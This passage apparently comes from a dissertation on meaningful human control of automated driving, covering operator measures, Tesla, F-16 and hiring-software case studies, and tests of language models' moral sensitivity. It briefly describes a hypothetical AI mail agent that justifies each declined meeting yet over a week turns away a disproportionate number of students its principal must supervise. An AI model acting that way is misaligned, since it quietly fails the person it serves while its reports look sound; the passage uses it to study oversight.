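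The tasks were simple and gave immediate feedback, and most of the students were engineers. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the model as a proof of concept and leaves more complex automation to future work.

### Why a causal share is not blame

The formula gives strange results if one reads it as a measure of moral responsibility. A driver who ignored every recommendation and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 per cent. A driver who examined each cyclist carefully and always agreed with the car would have a share of 0, the same as one who approved everything without looking. A driver who always did the opposite of the recommendation would also have a share of 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the action.

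The share is an average over many situations, whereas tracing concerns a particular outcome. Douer and Meyer say that their measures do not evaluate responsibility for a single past event. They describe another model that does, in which responsibility is 1 ÷ (N + 1) and N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the person's action would have made a difference. The driver's responsibility is 1 if braking alone would have saved the cyclist (N = 0), and one half if braking would have helped only with a working brake assistant (N = 1). This model comes closer to assessing responsibility for a crash, but it leaves out what the driver knew or should have known.

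The two can also differ because of an earlier choice. A commander who sends out a weapon and then has no further influence may deserve most of the blame for what it does. The model assigns whatever share of responsibility the driver does not have to the automation, which is not a person. The calculation leaves out the engineers who built the automation, although the outcome may trace back to one of them.

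A low share is more useful as evidence against blaming an operator. Douer and Meyer warn that people whom designers keep in the loop to handle unexpected events can become "moral crumple zones", who bear the moral and legal consequences when a system fails. If even an ideal operator could have determined only 12 per cent of the outcome, a manufacturer would struggle to justify naming the operator as the responsible person.

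### The sense of agency

Psychologists call the experience of controlling one's own actions, and events through them, the sense of agency. They can ask people about it or try to measure it indirectly. Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras introduced the best-known indirect measure in 2002. People pressed a key, heard a tone a quarter of a second later, and used a clock to report when each had occurred. When they pressed the key voluntarily, the press and the tone seemed closer together than they were, an effect called *intentional binding*. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart than they were. If a person perceives a gap of 250 milliseconds as 190, the binding is 60 milliseconds.

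Bruno Berberian and colleagues used both methods in a 2012 study of simulated flight, *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. As automation increased, participants reported less control and their binding became weaker. Designers could use such results to identify arrangements that leave operators feeling detached. This has some bearing on tracing, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require people motivated to prevent bad outcomes, and detached operators may be less motivated.

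Binding results do not easily support a claim that somebody satisfies the tracing condition. Binding concerns an action and an effect within a fraction of a second, but an engineer may have chosen the car's passing distance two years before the crash. A driver who sees the cyclist and does nothing has performed no action to time. A weak sense of agency also does not excuse anyone. In a 2016 experiment by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, people who harmed another participant under orders perceived a longer interval between action and effect than people who freely chose to do so, but few would conclude that following orders removes responsibility.

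Binding may not measure agency. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to match what people saw and felt with and without an intentional action, and found binding of the same size in both cases. They attribute this to a general tendency to perceive causes and effects as close in time. If so, strong binding would show only that the driver perceived a causal connection, perhaps between the car's action and its result.

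### Feeling responsible in every mode

In *Who's in charge?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020) compared how responsible drivers felt with the role they actually had on a real road. Twenty people drove a modified Volvo around the San Francisco Bay Area for about 90 minutes in rush-hour traffic. The car had a level 2 mode, which assisted a driver who remained responsible, and a level 4 mode, which took over completely in dense traffic and locked the steering wheel. A test driver hidden in the back seat simulated the level 4 mode by driving the car. The researchers explained beforehand what each mode could do and who was responsible in it.

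Under the instructions, drivers were responsible in the level 2 mode but not in the level 4 mode. Only two of the 20 drivers felt this way, and most felt responsible in both modes. Ten gave sitting in the driver's seat as a reason for feeling responsible at level 4, and four mentioned being able to switch the system on and off. At level 2, some thought the steering was so good that they did not need to intervene.

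An evaluator who asked only about level 2 would have recorded that most drivers correctly felt responsible. But many would have given the same answer in any mode, so their answer was not evidence that they understood the mode they were in. Some may have been thinking of the law rather than the instructions, and a driver who thinks a court would hold them responsible at level 4 is not necessarily wrong.

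### What Tesla drivers said about both conditions

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) assesses both conditions using the 103 interviews with Tesla users, except for four that were in German. Because the earlier findings on trust come from the same interviews, this study cannot independently confirm them.

To assess tracking, they examined what drivers said about emergency braking, collision warnings, lane keeping and blind spot monitoring. They counted the manufacturer's expectations as tracked if the feature behaved as Tesla's specifications described, and the driver's expectations as tracked if the driver expressed trust or a feeling of safety. Of the 14 typical situations they list, the car tracked both in five, only the manufacturer's in three and neither in six. Lane keeping and blind spot monitoring did best. Emergency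 braking sometimes prevented a collision the driver had not seen coming, but at other times it braked unnecessarily or failed to react to debris.

One of the three mixed cases resembles the car that drives too close to cyclists. The lane-keeping system kept the car in its lane, as Tesla intended, but the driver felt unsafe because the car came "far too close" to parked vehicles.

The results cannot show whether trust and perceived safety are good evidence of tracking, because this definition of tracking includes them. Suryana and colleagues found no case in which a feature malfunctioned and the driver still felt positive about it, but in the 2024 analysis of the same interviews, drivers felt safe in 13 of 50 failures. The two analyses do not strictly contradict each other, because the earlier one judged manoeuvres against the driver's expectations instead of Tesla's specifications. But depending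 on the standard used, an evaluator could report that drivers' feelings reveal every failure or that they miss about a quarter.

For tracing, Suryana and colleagues chose to assess the driver, because Tesla assigns responsibility to the driver. They took their criteria from Tesla's instructions. The numbers in the table are counts of drivers, and one driver can appear in several entries.

| Criterion | What drivers said |
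|---|---|
| Knowledge: hands on the wheel | Both hands 39, one hand 13, depends on the system in use 16 |
| Knowledge: staying alert | Observe the surroundings 17, answers about highways 7, depends on the system in use 26 |
| Capability: ready to correct the car | With the steering wheel 19, with the pedals 10, depends on the system in use 28 |
| Moral awareness | Agree to maintain control and responsibility 19 |

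Drivers were generally more careful with Full Self-Driving Beta than with Autopilot because they considered it riskier. One driver described resting their hands under the wheel on the highway and jiggling it whenever a prompt appeared. Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully satisfies meaningful human control, partly because drivers who accepted responsibility still did not always supervise properly.

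The evidence for that acceptance is weaker than it seems. Only 19 of the 99 drivers gave an answer that the researchers could classify, and the researchers had to infer the question from drivers who read it aloud. They also kept only categories that at least five drivers mentioned, so up to four could have rejected responsibility without appearing in the results. Some drivers who accepted responsibility were thinking of the law. One said that blaming Autopilot would fail in court, which shows awareness of liability but not whether the driver thought that blame would be fair.

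The knowledge criteria have a different weakness. A driver could know and follow every instruction, including Tesla's instruction to keep both hands on the wheel, without knowing that bright sunlight can blind a camera. Tracing requires that kind of technical understanding.

Whether careless supervision counts against tracing depends on how one reads the tracing condition. If the condition requires only understanding, a crash is easy to trace to a driver who knows the car's limits, accepts responsibility and then looks away, much as it is to the drunk driver. If it also requires someone able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, the inattentive driver does not satisfy it. The study does not show that tracing fails altogether on either reading, because the researchers assessed only drivers and an engineer at Tesla might satisfy the condition.

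### Can behaviour reveal tracing?

In the dissertation, Suryana concludes that behavioural data capture aspects of tracking but cannot by themselves reveal tracing. This conclusion is based partly on the simulator experiment with the motorcyclist, which supports the two claims to different degrees.

The measured distance from the motorcyclist is relevant to tracking because it shows whether the driver and car together responded to the motorcyclist's safety. But the experiment had no matched trip without the motorcyclist, so it did not test whether the response depended on that safety concern. The only link it confirmed involved drivers feeling understood by the car, which never adapted to anyone. The results therefore support a modest version of the claim, that behaviour is the right kind of evidence for tracking, more than they support any particular measure.

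Feeling responsible is not the same as tracing, so the lack of a link between takeovers and felt responsibility is weak support for the claim about tracing. Even if takeovers had predicted felt responsibility perfectly, the evaluator still would not have known whether the drivers understood the car, which tracing requires.

The definition supports the conclusion better, because a driver can make the same swerve by reflex or from knowledge of the car, and no driver's behaviour can show what an engineer understood. Behaviour is still some evidence, since a driver who repeatedly takes over just before the car reaches the places where it fails has probably learned something about its limits.

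One of the propositions for debate that accompany the dissertation is that drivers will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The interviews suggest that perceived risk is connected to alertness. But most of Novakazi's drivers felt responsible even when the car had taken over, and many said this was because they were in the driver's seat. Perceived danger may therefore do more to keep drivers watching than to make them feel responsible.

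### Blaming drivers who had little chance to act

If operators' feelings are an unreliable guide to blameworthiness, one might ask other people instead. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which two drivers shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

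In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues examined more directly whether people take the driver's ability into account. Participants judged a crash in which the automation failed and the driver had to take over at once. They recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver more than the vehicle or its manufacturer.

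The participants might have had a defensible reason for blaming the driver, who chose to switch the system on and knew it needed supervision. This reason holds only if the driver could have foreseen being unable to respond in time. Tesla told users of Full Self-Driving Beta to "be prepared to act immediately", but a driver who has read that instruction may not know how hard it is to follow after half an hour in which the car has made no mistakes. The crashes in Victor's test-track experiments suggest that even trained drivers can fail to follow it.

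Agreement between drivers and the public would therefore not settle who deserves blame. Both may hold the driver responsible because the manual assigns responsibility to the driver. Felt and attributed responsibility would then match even if the driver had no fair chance to save the cyclist and the person who could have changed the passing distance was an engineer whom nobody had asked.

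## Looking for cases where scores and conditions disagree

A dissociation is a case in which an operator measure is good although the tracking or tracing condition fails, or poor although the condition holds. Some studies have already found small dissociations. Tesla drivers sometimes felt safe when the car had not done what they wanted, and drivers in a simulator felt understood by a car that followed a fixed path. To find out how much scores and conditions can disagree, an evaluator has to look for more cases in recall documents, records of prevented accidents and experiments.

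### How to record a case

The evaluator can sort cases into a table with rows for good and poor scores and columns for whether the condition was met. The tracking and tracing conditions need separate tables because one event can meet the tracing condition and fail the tracking condition.

For each case, the evaluator should note whether the score was measured or inferred. Some inferences are safe, such as that a pilot who has fainted would answer no SAGAT questions. Others show only that a good score was possible. Knowing that an alert driver could have supervised a faulty car, for example, does not tell us how many of its drivers were alert.

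Even a hypothetical case in which scores are good but tracking fails can refute the claim that good scores guarantee tracking. Refuting the weaker claim that good scores make tracking more likely requires knowing how common such cases are, which a collection of striking examples does not show.

The evaluator should then check whether a mistake in the analysis could explain each case. The analysis may have counted the wrong person's reasons, left out part of the system, or compared a score from one moment with behaviour from another.

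The table below sorts the cases for tracking.

| Operator scores | Tracking holds | Tracking fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Tesla drivers who felt safe when the car did what they wanted (scores measured) | Cars designed to roll through stop signs (scores inferred); professionals advised by discriminatory software (some scores measured) |
| Poor | F-16 with an unconscious pilot (scores inferred); emergency braking for a distracted driver (scores inferred) | The fatal Autopilot crash of 2016, if the driver was not monitoring the car, as Tesla argued (scores inferred) |

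### Cars designed to roll through stop signs

In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to cars with an early version of Full Self-Driving Beta. It let them pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles an hour (9 kilometres an hour) without first stopping. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car did this only if seven conditions held:

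- the function was on in the car's settings
- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- it was travelling below 5.6 miles an hour
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- visibility was sufficient
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less

Otherwise the car came to a complete stop. Tesla discussed the function with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), twice in January 2022. It then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with another update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused. In its recall letter, NHTSA (2022) warned that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. The car news site Motor Authority said this is also illegal in most states.

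Nobody seems to have measured the drivers' awareness or workload, but good scores are easy to imagine. Suppose a driver has deliberately turned the function on. She watches the junction, knows that the car will roll through it, feels no strain and trusts the car. She could correctly tell an evaluator what the car would do at the sign, and she would have no reason to brake. Tesla also listed no warning that could occur, so the evaluator would have no alarm from which to time a takeover.

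The car responded to several good reasons. It stopped if it detected a cyclist near the junction, and it responded to the sign to some extent, since it could roll through only at low speed. But the law requires a complete stop whether or not anybody else is there, and the car kept rolling when the junction was empty.

A defender of the function could reply that the car tracked the reasons of the driver, who wanted to save time at empty junctions. The case of the commander who knowingly uses a weapon unlawfully seems to support this reply, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold cars to the public traffic rules. They add that people who agree on the tracking condition can still disagree about which norms are relevant, and therefore about whether a system meets it.

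The unwritten conventions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have in mind govern how road users interact, but this function worked only when the car detected no other road users. Even if most drivers roll through empty junctions, the defender would be appealing to a different kind of convention. I would count the law among the relevant reasons here, because a stop sign protects people who had no say in the setting, including a cyclist whom the car has failed to detect. Anyone who counts only the driver's reasons will see no disagreement between the scores and the conditions.

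A more ambitious reply is that the system includes the manufacturer and the regulator, so the recall was the system's response to the law. Santoni de Sio and colleagues do use "system" broadly enough to cover policy-makers and traffic regulations. But the cars could roll through stop signs for the 15 months between the first update and the decision to recall. The recall also changed the software, so it cannot support a tracking claim about the earlier version. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of all 362,758 cars with Full Self-Driving Beta, and failing to come to a complete stop was again among the examples of unsafe behaviour.

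### Professionals advised by discriminatory software

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) provides some measured scores from a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. They then trained software to predict how well each applicant would do.

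The generic version of the software used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The fair version left out gender and nationality. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants, with advice from one of the versions or with none. Personnel professionals chose whom to hire for the adding task, and bankers chose whom to lend to. Their pay depended partly on the performance of an applicant they had chosen.

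The researchers told the professionals who used the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers excluded about a third of the people who started the survey because they failed questions that checked their understanding of the experiment. The rest were relatively confident in their choices and, on average, gave the software moderately positive ratings for fairness and accuracy. Gaudeul and colleagues found no difference between the ratings of the fair and the discriminatory version.

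Gender should not have affected the professionals' decisions, but without software they favoured women. With the fair version this preference disappeared, and with the generic version they favoured men. The generic version also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. The researchers held the applicants' other characteristics constant when estimating these effects, so the comparison resembles the matched pairs of a tracking test.

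An override rate would not have revealed this. Even when the software graded one applicant two levels above the other, the professionals rejected its advice in about 45 per cent of cases, so they were not simply approving its recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, attribute these rejections to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software. The generic version would probably have favoured men more strongly on its own, so the professionals may have reduced the discrimination without preventing it.

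One could object that fairness was the wrong reason to look for, because the researchers paid the professionals to pick applicants who performed well. The generic version of the software predicted performance correctly more than 91 per cent of the time and the fair version 84.5 per cent, so gender and nationality apparently helped with the prediction. Perhaps the professionals and the software together tracked the reason the experiment gave them, which was performance.

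The results do not support this. Bankers who used the generic version chose applicants who repaid 110 points on average, but would have received 120 by following its advice. Bankers without software received 109, which was not significantly better than choosing at random. The figure of 120 probably overstates how well the software performs, because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants. But the bankers' choices were no better with the software than without it, so the people and the software together tracked performance poorly too.

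Scores and conditions therefore still disagree here despite the objection about whose reasons count, but the evidence that the scores were good is limited. Nobody measured situation awareness or workload. Everyone passed the comprehension questions because the researchers had removed those who failed. The other scores are the professionals' own ratings. The case shows that informed and confident people with a high override rate can still make discriminatory decisions, but not whether people who had done well on a SAGAT test about discrimination would do so too.

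### An F-16 with an unconscious pilot

On 5 May 2016 a trainee was practising combat manoeuvres in an F-16 fighter over the American Southwest when the force of a turn made him faint. The aircraft began a steep descent from 17,000 feet (about 5,200 metres) at full power, according to Ferguson's *Point of recovery*, the US Air Force's description of the cockpit video. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then took over and rolled the aircraft upright.

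*Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, an official Air Force article by Thuloweit, describes how Auto GCAS works. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a ground profile derived from stored elevation data. When the predicted path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the ground.

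Nobody measured the trainee's awareness, but we can safely infer that he would have scored poorly. He could not have answered a question, pressed a button in response to a beep or taken over. His instructor told him several times over the radio to recover, and he remembered hearing this only as he woke up.

The aircraft still responded to the reason that mattered. If it had made the same dive over a mountain instead of a valley, its predicted path would have met the ground sooner, and the autopilot would have pulled up sooner. The trainee could not intend to pull up while unconscious, but he had a more distal reason to, surviving the flight. The Air Force also wanted to keep its pilot and aircraft. The nearness of the ground was also a normative reason to climb, so the case does not depend on which kind of reason tracking concerns.

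On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system's behaviour has to vary as human reasons require, and people can arrange for that in advance. They explicitly do not require the system to have any general capacity for moral understanding. The system can therefore respond to human reasons even if it only reacts to terrain, much as a thermostat reacts to temperature.

Thuloweit reports that the automatic recovery had already started when the trainee woke up and pulled on the stick, so he may have helped to save the aircraft but did not begin the recovery. Even if he was fully aware a minute earlier, averaging his awareness over the whole flight might produce a good score while hiding the period in which he needed rescuing. When the score and the behaviour are compared at the same moment, they clearly diverge.

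However, the rescue is evidence of tracking only for ground avoidance, since in 2016 engineers were still working on a version that would avoid both the ground and other aircraft. A conscious pilot's immediate intentions also still count, because the computer takes over only if the pilot does not override it, as The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* explains.

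The system had saved four pilots by August 2016. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's account, later credited it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Two of the later rescues involved pilots who fainted over Nevada in 2020, according to Popular Science.

These figures count only successes, but evidence of tracking must also include the occasions when the system should leave the pilot alone. An autopilot that pulled up every few minutes for no reason would also prevent many crashes, but it would track the danger badly. In an evaluation of a similar system for light aircraft, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), researchers examined both how well the system prevented collisions and how often it interfered inappropriately with the pilot.

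### Emergency braking for a distracted driver

Automatic emergency braking may produce the same kind of mismatch on ordinary roads. Suppose a driver is reading a message when the lorry ahead stops. The driver would answer questions about the lorry wrongly, but the car still responds to the danger and brakes in time.

The published evidence for this is much weaker than for the F-16. Some of the interviewed Tesla drivers reported such rescues, but nobody tested what they knew at the time. A driver who misses one lorry because he is checking his mirror might still answer most awareness questions correctly, so a surprising rescue does not show that the driver would have scored poorly.

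It is also unclear whether the tracking condition was met, because other drivers reported unnecessary or missed braking. An evaluator could list emergency braking in the table as a likely case, but would need data on both the driver's attention and the car's mistakes to confirm it.

### Sorting the cases for tracing

Because the person who satisfies tracing need not be the operator, the table notes where a case concerns tracing to the operator only.

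| Operator scores | Tracing holds | Tracing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A driver who knowingly turned on rolling stops and accepts responsibility for them (scores inferred) | An informed operator without time or authority, for tracing to that operator (hypothetical); a commander who knows the battlefield but overrates the weapon (hypothetical) |
| Poor or absent | An F-16 pilot who learned about the system before fainting (scores inferred); a driverless service with a suitable engineer (hypothetical) | A test-track driver who crashed without knowing that they had to act, for tracing to that driver (intervention measured) |

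The rolling-stop cars now belong in a different column. They failed to track the law because Tesla designed them that way, which makes the behaviour unusually easy to trace. Tesla could list the exact speed and the seven conditions, so somebody at the company evidently understood what the cars would do. Tesla also acknowledged a safety defect in *Important Safety Recall*, its letter to owners. Neither document shows that an individual engineer accepted responsibility, but a driver who chose the setting knowing fully what it did could also satisfy the tracing condition.

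### An informed operator who cannot change the outcome

Suppose a remote operator supervises an automated car that leaves only 80 centimetres when passing cyclists. She knows the distance and that it is unlawful. She has reported the problem twice, but she is not allowed to change the setting, and the video reaches her only half a second before the car passes a cyclist. She would do very well on an awareness test and might report a moderate workload. If the car hit the cyclist, it would still be wrong to trace the outcome to her.

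Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a philosophical example with the same structure. A captain orders Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and will have all of them shot if he refuses. Jim fully understands the situation and his choice makes a difference, but the philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, who created the choice.

The closest real evidence to this case comes from the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals. They saw themselves as representatives of their employer, and none expressed a willingness to challenge its guidelines. If fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. They also said they needed better guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

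This evidence concerns the professionals' willingness to ignore the software more than their authority to do so, because the researchers had told them they were free to ignore it. Most were managers, as only about 5 per cent of the full sample had nobody reporting to them. A manager who could challenge a discriminatory guideline but prefers not to differs from the remote operator, who cannot change the car's path. Victor's test-track drivers are closer to a case of having too little time, but most of them avoided the object.

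A literal reading of the definition supports a strong reply to the remote operator's case. The definition mentions understanding but not time or authority, and the operator understands a great deal. But she cannot correctly understand that blaming her would be legitimate, because it would not be. On the stricter reading, tracing also requires the ability to prevent bad outcomes, which she lacks.

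One might reply instead that she became responsible earlier, when she agreed to work with equipment she knew was inadequate. An operator who noticed the problem and told nobody could bear some responsibility, like the pilot who neglects to check the collision avoidance system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make such checks too difficult. But this operator reported the problem twice, so most of the responsibility shifts to whoever ignored her.

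I think the most convincing reply is that tracing still holds if the person who ignored her reports understood the car and their own responsibility. In that case, the good awareness score was misleading about the operator, but tracing did not fail for the system as a whole. Tracing fails completely only if nobody has that understanding, as in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the programmers and the overconfident commanders. Such a commander could still answer every question about the battlefield correctly.

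### Tracing without an attentive operator

The F-16 trainee's case shows how the tracing condition could hold despite a very poor score. Thuloweit reports that pilots in the trainee's squadron learn beforehand what the collision avoidance system does. Fainting did not erase that knowledge. The engineers and test pilots who had approved the system also understood it far better than he did.

Tracing requires people to know what a system can do, not how its code works. The instructor's admission that he had not really thought about the software or the testing behind the system therefore does not show that tracing failed. But attending a briefing does not prove understanding, and we can only infer that the trainee, or one of the engineers, also understood their own responsibility.

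A driverless service is a more extreme case, because it has no driver whose awareness or workload could be scored. Suppose a company runs automated shuttles in a town, and its safety engineer has studied how they treat cyclists and the lighting in which they fail to detect them. She can take the shuttles off the road, and she knows that others may blame her if she doesn't. The tracing condition is then met, at least for failures she could foresee. This fits the theory, since Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe meaningful human control as possible without any operational control by a human operator.

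A defender of operator measures could fairly say that a missing score can't conflict with a condition. The shuttles show that tracing does not require a good operator score, but they don't show that a poor score is misleading. A real disagreement would arise if the company also employed a remote supervisor who fell asleep during an evaluation and missed every question. His poor score would be excellent evidence against tracing an accident to him, but the accident could still be traced to the engineer. The score might also reveal a safety problem that she ought to deal with.

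A more serious difficulty is that a company is not a person. Its lawyers may accept liability for every accident even if no employee understands how the shuttles treat cyclists. Santoni de Sio and colleagues draw on a classification that distinguishes gaps in culpability (whether anyone deserves blame) from gaps in people's ability to explain a system's behaviour or meet their obligations. Compensating an injured cyclist does not by itself close any of these gaps. Without the engineer or someone like her, tracing would fail for the driverless service, even if the company paid readily.

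## Testing tracking and tracing directly and validating a measure

To find out how often operator scores mislead, an evaluator has to measure tracking and tracing themselves and compare the results with the scores.

### Building scenario pairs

The evaluator starts by listing the people whose reasons matter and what each reason requires of the system. On a narrow road with a solid centre line, the list might include a driver who wants to arrive on time, a cyclist who wants room and a legislator who has banned crossing the line.

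Interviews can help fill in the list. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts discussed an automated car behind a cyclist on such a road. Only one explicitly said the car should stay behind. Another thought staying there next to an empty lane would seem "stupid" to human drivers. Cyclists or police officers might have answered differently, so the evaluator should interview them too.

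Language models could help find omissions from the list. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models wrote marking schemes for moral cases that covered 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in human-written ones, and listed more than twice as many considerations overall. But Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that several models were worse than people at picking out morally important features among irrelevant details. A person should therefore decide which of a model's suggestions belong on the list.

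The two scenes in each relevant pair must then differ in one fact that gives somebody a reason, and they must call for different behaviour. If a car on a wide road leaves 1.6 metres for both a cyclist and a row of cones, it obeys the law both times, so the pair does not show what the car responds to. On a road too narrow for 1.5 metres, the car should wait behind the cyclist but may pass the cones slowly. If it waits behind both, it is merely cautious, and if it passes both, it is not responding to the cyclist.

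An evaluator who builds a pair from a real incident should change as little as possible. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), which describes a way to question a car's software about its past decisions, recommends changes that do not require replaying a very different history. For example, the evaluator could replace the cyclist with cones just before the car starts to pass, but should not suppose that the car had taken another road.

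The evaluator also needs control pairs, in which only an irrelevant fact changes. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight language models this way. They wrote 1,000 short moral cases and added unrelated stories, details or old chat messages. A model that recognises the morally relevant features should name the same ones with and without the additions, so nobody has to judge whether each answer is right. The additions changed how many features the models listed, but the content of their answers changed little.

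Two of their precautions would also work for cars. They had experts check whether a sample of the added details was irrelevant, and they chose mostly details that could plausibly distract a model. A shadow shaped like a person is therefore a better control than the colour of the driver's socks, which is unlikely to distract a car. But control pairs are not enough by themselves, because a car that did the same thing in every situation would pass them all.

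Some reasons concern a pattern of decisions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an AI agent that answers mail for the head of a research group. It can justify every meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students, whom she has a duty to supervise. To detect this, an evaluator would have to compare whole weeks rather than single decisions, for example a week in which most short-notice requests came from students and one in which the same requests came from journalists.

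### Thirty of forty relevant pairs

In this invented example, the evaluator tests an automated car on 40 relevant pairs and 40 control pairs. For relevant pairs, the last column counts changes in the required direction. For control pairs, it counts any change large enough to matter, judged by a limit set beforehand.

| Kind of pair | Fact that differs | Pairs | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | A pedestrian walks towards the kerb or away from it | 10 | 10 |
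| Relevant | The lorry ahead is stationary or moving | 10 | 10 |
| Relevant | The ambulance behind has its siren on or off | 10 | 8 |
| Relevant | A cyclist or a row of cones is ahead on a narrow road | 10 | 2 |
| Control | A billboard shows a child or a landscape | 10 | 5 |
| Control | A shadow does or does not cross the lane | 10 | 3 |
| Control | The parked cars are red or grey | 10 | 0 |
| Control | The radio plays music or news | 10 | 0 |

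The car made the right change in 30 of 40 relevant pairs (75 per cent) and a needless change in 8 of 40 controls (20 per cent). The difference is 55 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 34 to 69. The car's behaviour depends more on the relevant facts than on the irrelevant ones.

The car responds properly to cyclists in only 2 of 10 pairs, so the high total does not show that it satisfies the tracking condition. An evaluator who required proper responses in, say, 95 per cent of pairs for each kind of road user would conclude that the car fails for cyclists. The controls also suggest that the car mistakes pictures of children for children.

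Some of the needless changes may be ordinary variation. The evaluator can check this by running each scene twice without altering it. If the car behaves differently the second time in 6 of 40 scenes, the 8 changes in the control pairs are mostly ordinary variation.

The evaluator should also run the series with and without a driver who is free to intervene. If the result for cyclists rises from 2 of 10 to 9 of 10 with a driver, the car and driver together respond fairly well, but only because the driver corrects the car. An awareness or workload score would then help predict when the driver might fail to correct it.

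### A published test with a cyclist

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. The model decides whether a car should cross a double solid line to overtake a slow cyclist. Most experts in an earlier study had recommended overtaking despite the ban on crossing the line.

Given only a description of the task, GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions never overtook. The researchers then added 13 kinds of human reasons to the instructions, including safety, legality, efficiency and comfort. When they also told GPT-4.1 to reason in steps or compare the options, it overtook in all 30 runs.

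In the main experiment, the researchers included a picture of an oncoming vehicle in every run and varied the other facts in 120 combinations, with 30 runs of each. They used a statistical model to estimate how each change on its own affected the chance of overtaking, which was 12.4 per cent at baseline.

| Change | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| The oncoming vehicle is 8.5 seconds from a collision instead of 1.7 | 74.3% |
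| Another vehicle is behind the car | 34.9% |
| The passenger is in a hurry | 5.6% |
| The car has followed the cyclist for 24 seconds instead of 12 | 11.9% (not significant) |
| The model may explain its decision in only a few sentences | 0.2% |

The first result is what tracking requires, since a larger safety margin made overtaking more likely. The last resembles a failed control pair, because explanation length had the largest effect in the statistical model although it has nothing to do with the road. This result matters even if the length limit left the model less room to reason, which is more like tiring a driver than changing a billboard. A car has to decide quickly, and the researchers used the short explanations when they let the model direct a car in a simulator. There, the model responded to the presence of an oncoming vehicle but hardly at all to its distance.

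The result for the vehicle behind is also less reassuring than it looks. In an earlier stage without oncoming traffic, adding a vehicle behind reduced overtaking from 23 of 30 runs to 12. Baum and colleagues adopt the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that a fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. But it is hard to see why a vehicle behind should count against overtaking only when the road ahead is clear, so the model was probably just unstable.

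Suryana and colleagues had also selected the instructions that made the model agree best with the experts, which they list as a limitation. They did not include a control with an equally long but irrelevant text, so some of the change may have come from the instructions being longer, regardless of their content.

### Scoring a path by several people's reasons

Scenario pairs require somebody to decide beforehand what the car should do when reasons conflict. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, instead score each possible path by how well it serves several people. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, had already expressed tracking as a sum over individual reasons, also for a car overtaking a cyclist. The newer formula adds weights for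 people as well as reasons:

S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(T)

Fᵢⱼ(T) is a score from 0 to 1 for how well path T satisfies reason j of person i, averaged over the trip. The weight αᵢⱼ is the importance of that reason to that person, and wᵢ is that person's importance. The balance factor B(w) is 1 if everyone has equal weight and falls to 0 if anyone has none.

An average score can hide how badly a path serves one person. In an invented example with equal weights, one path scores 0.9 for a policymaker, 0.8 for a driver and 0.4 for a cyclist, while another scores 0.7 for all three. Both average 0.7. The balance factor cannot separate them, because it depends on the weights and multiplies every path's score by the same number. It therefore cannot change which path scores highest, unless it makes every score zero. The published value of the factor also seems to be wrong, because the paper gives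 0.487 for weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but its formula gives about 0.40.

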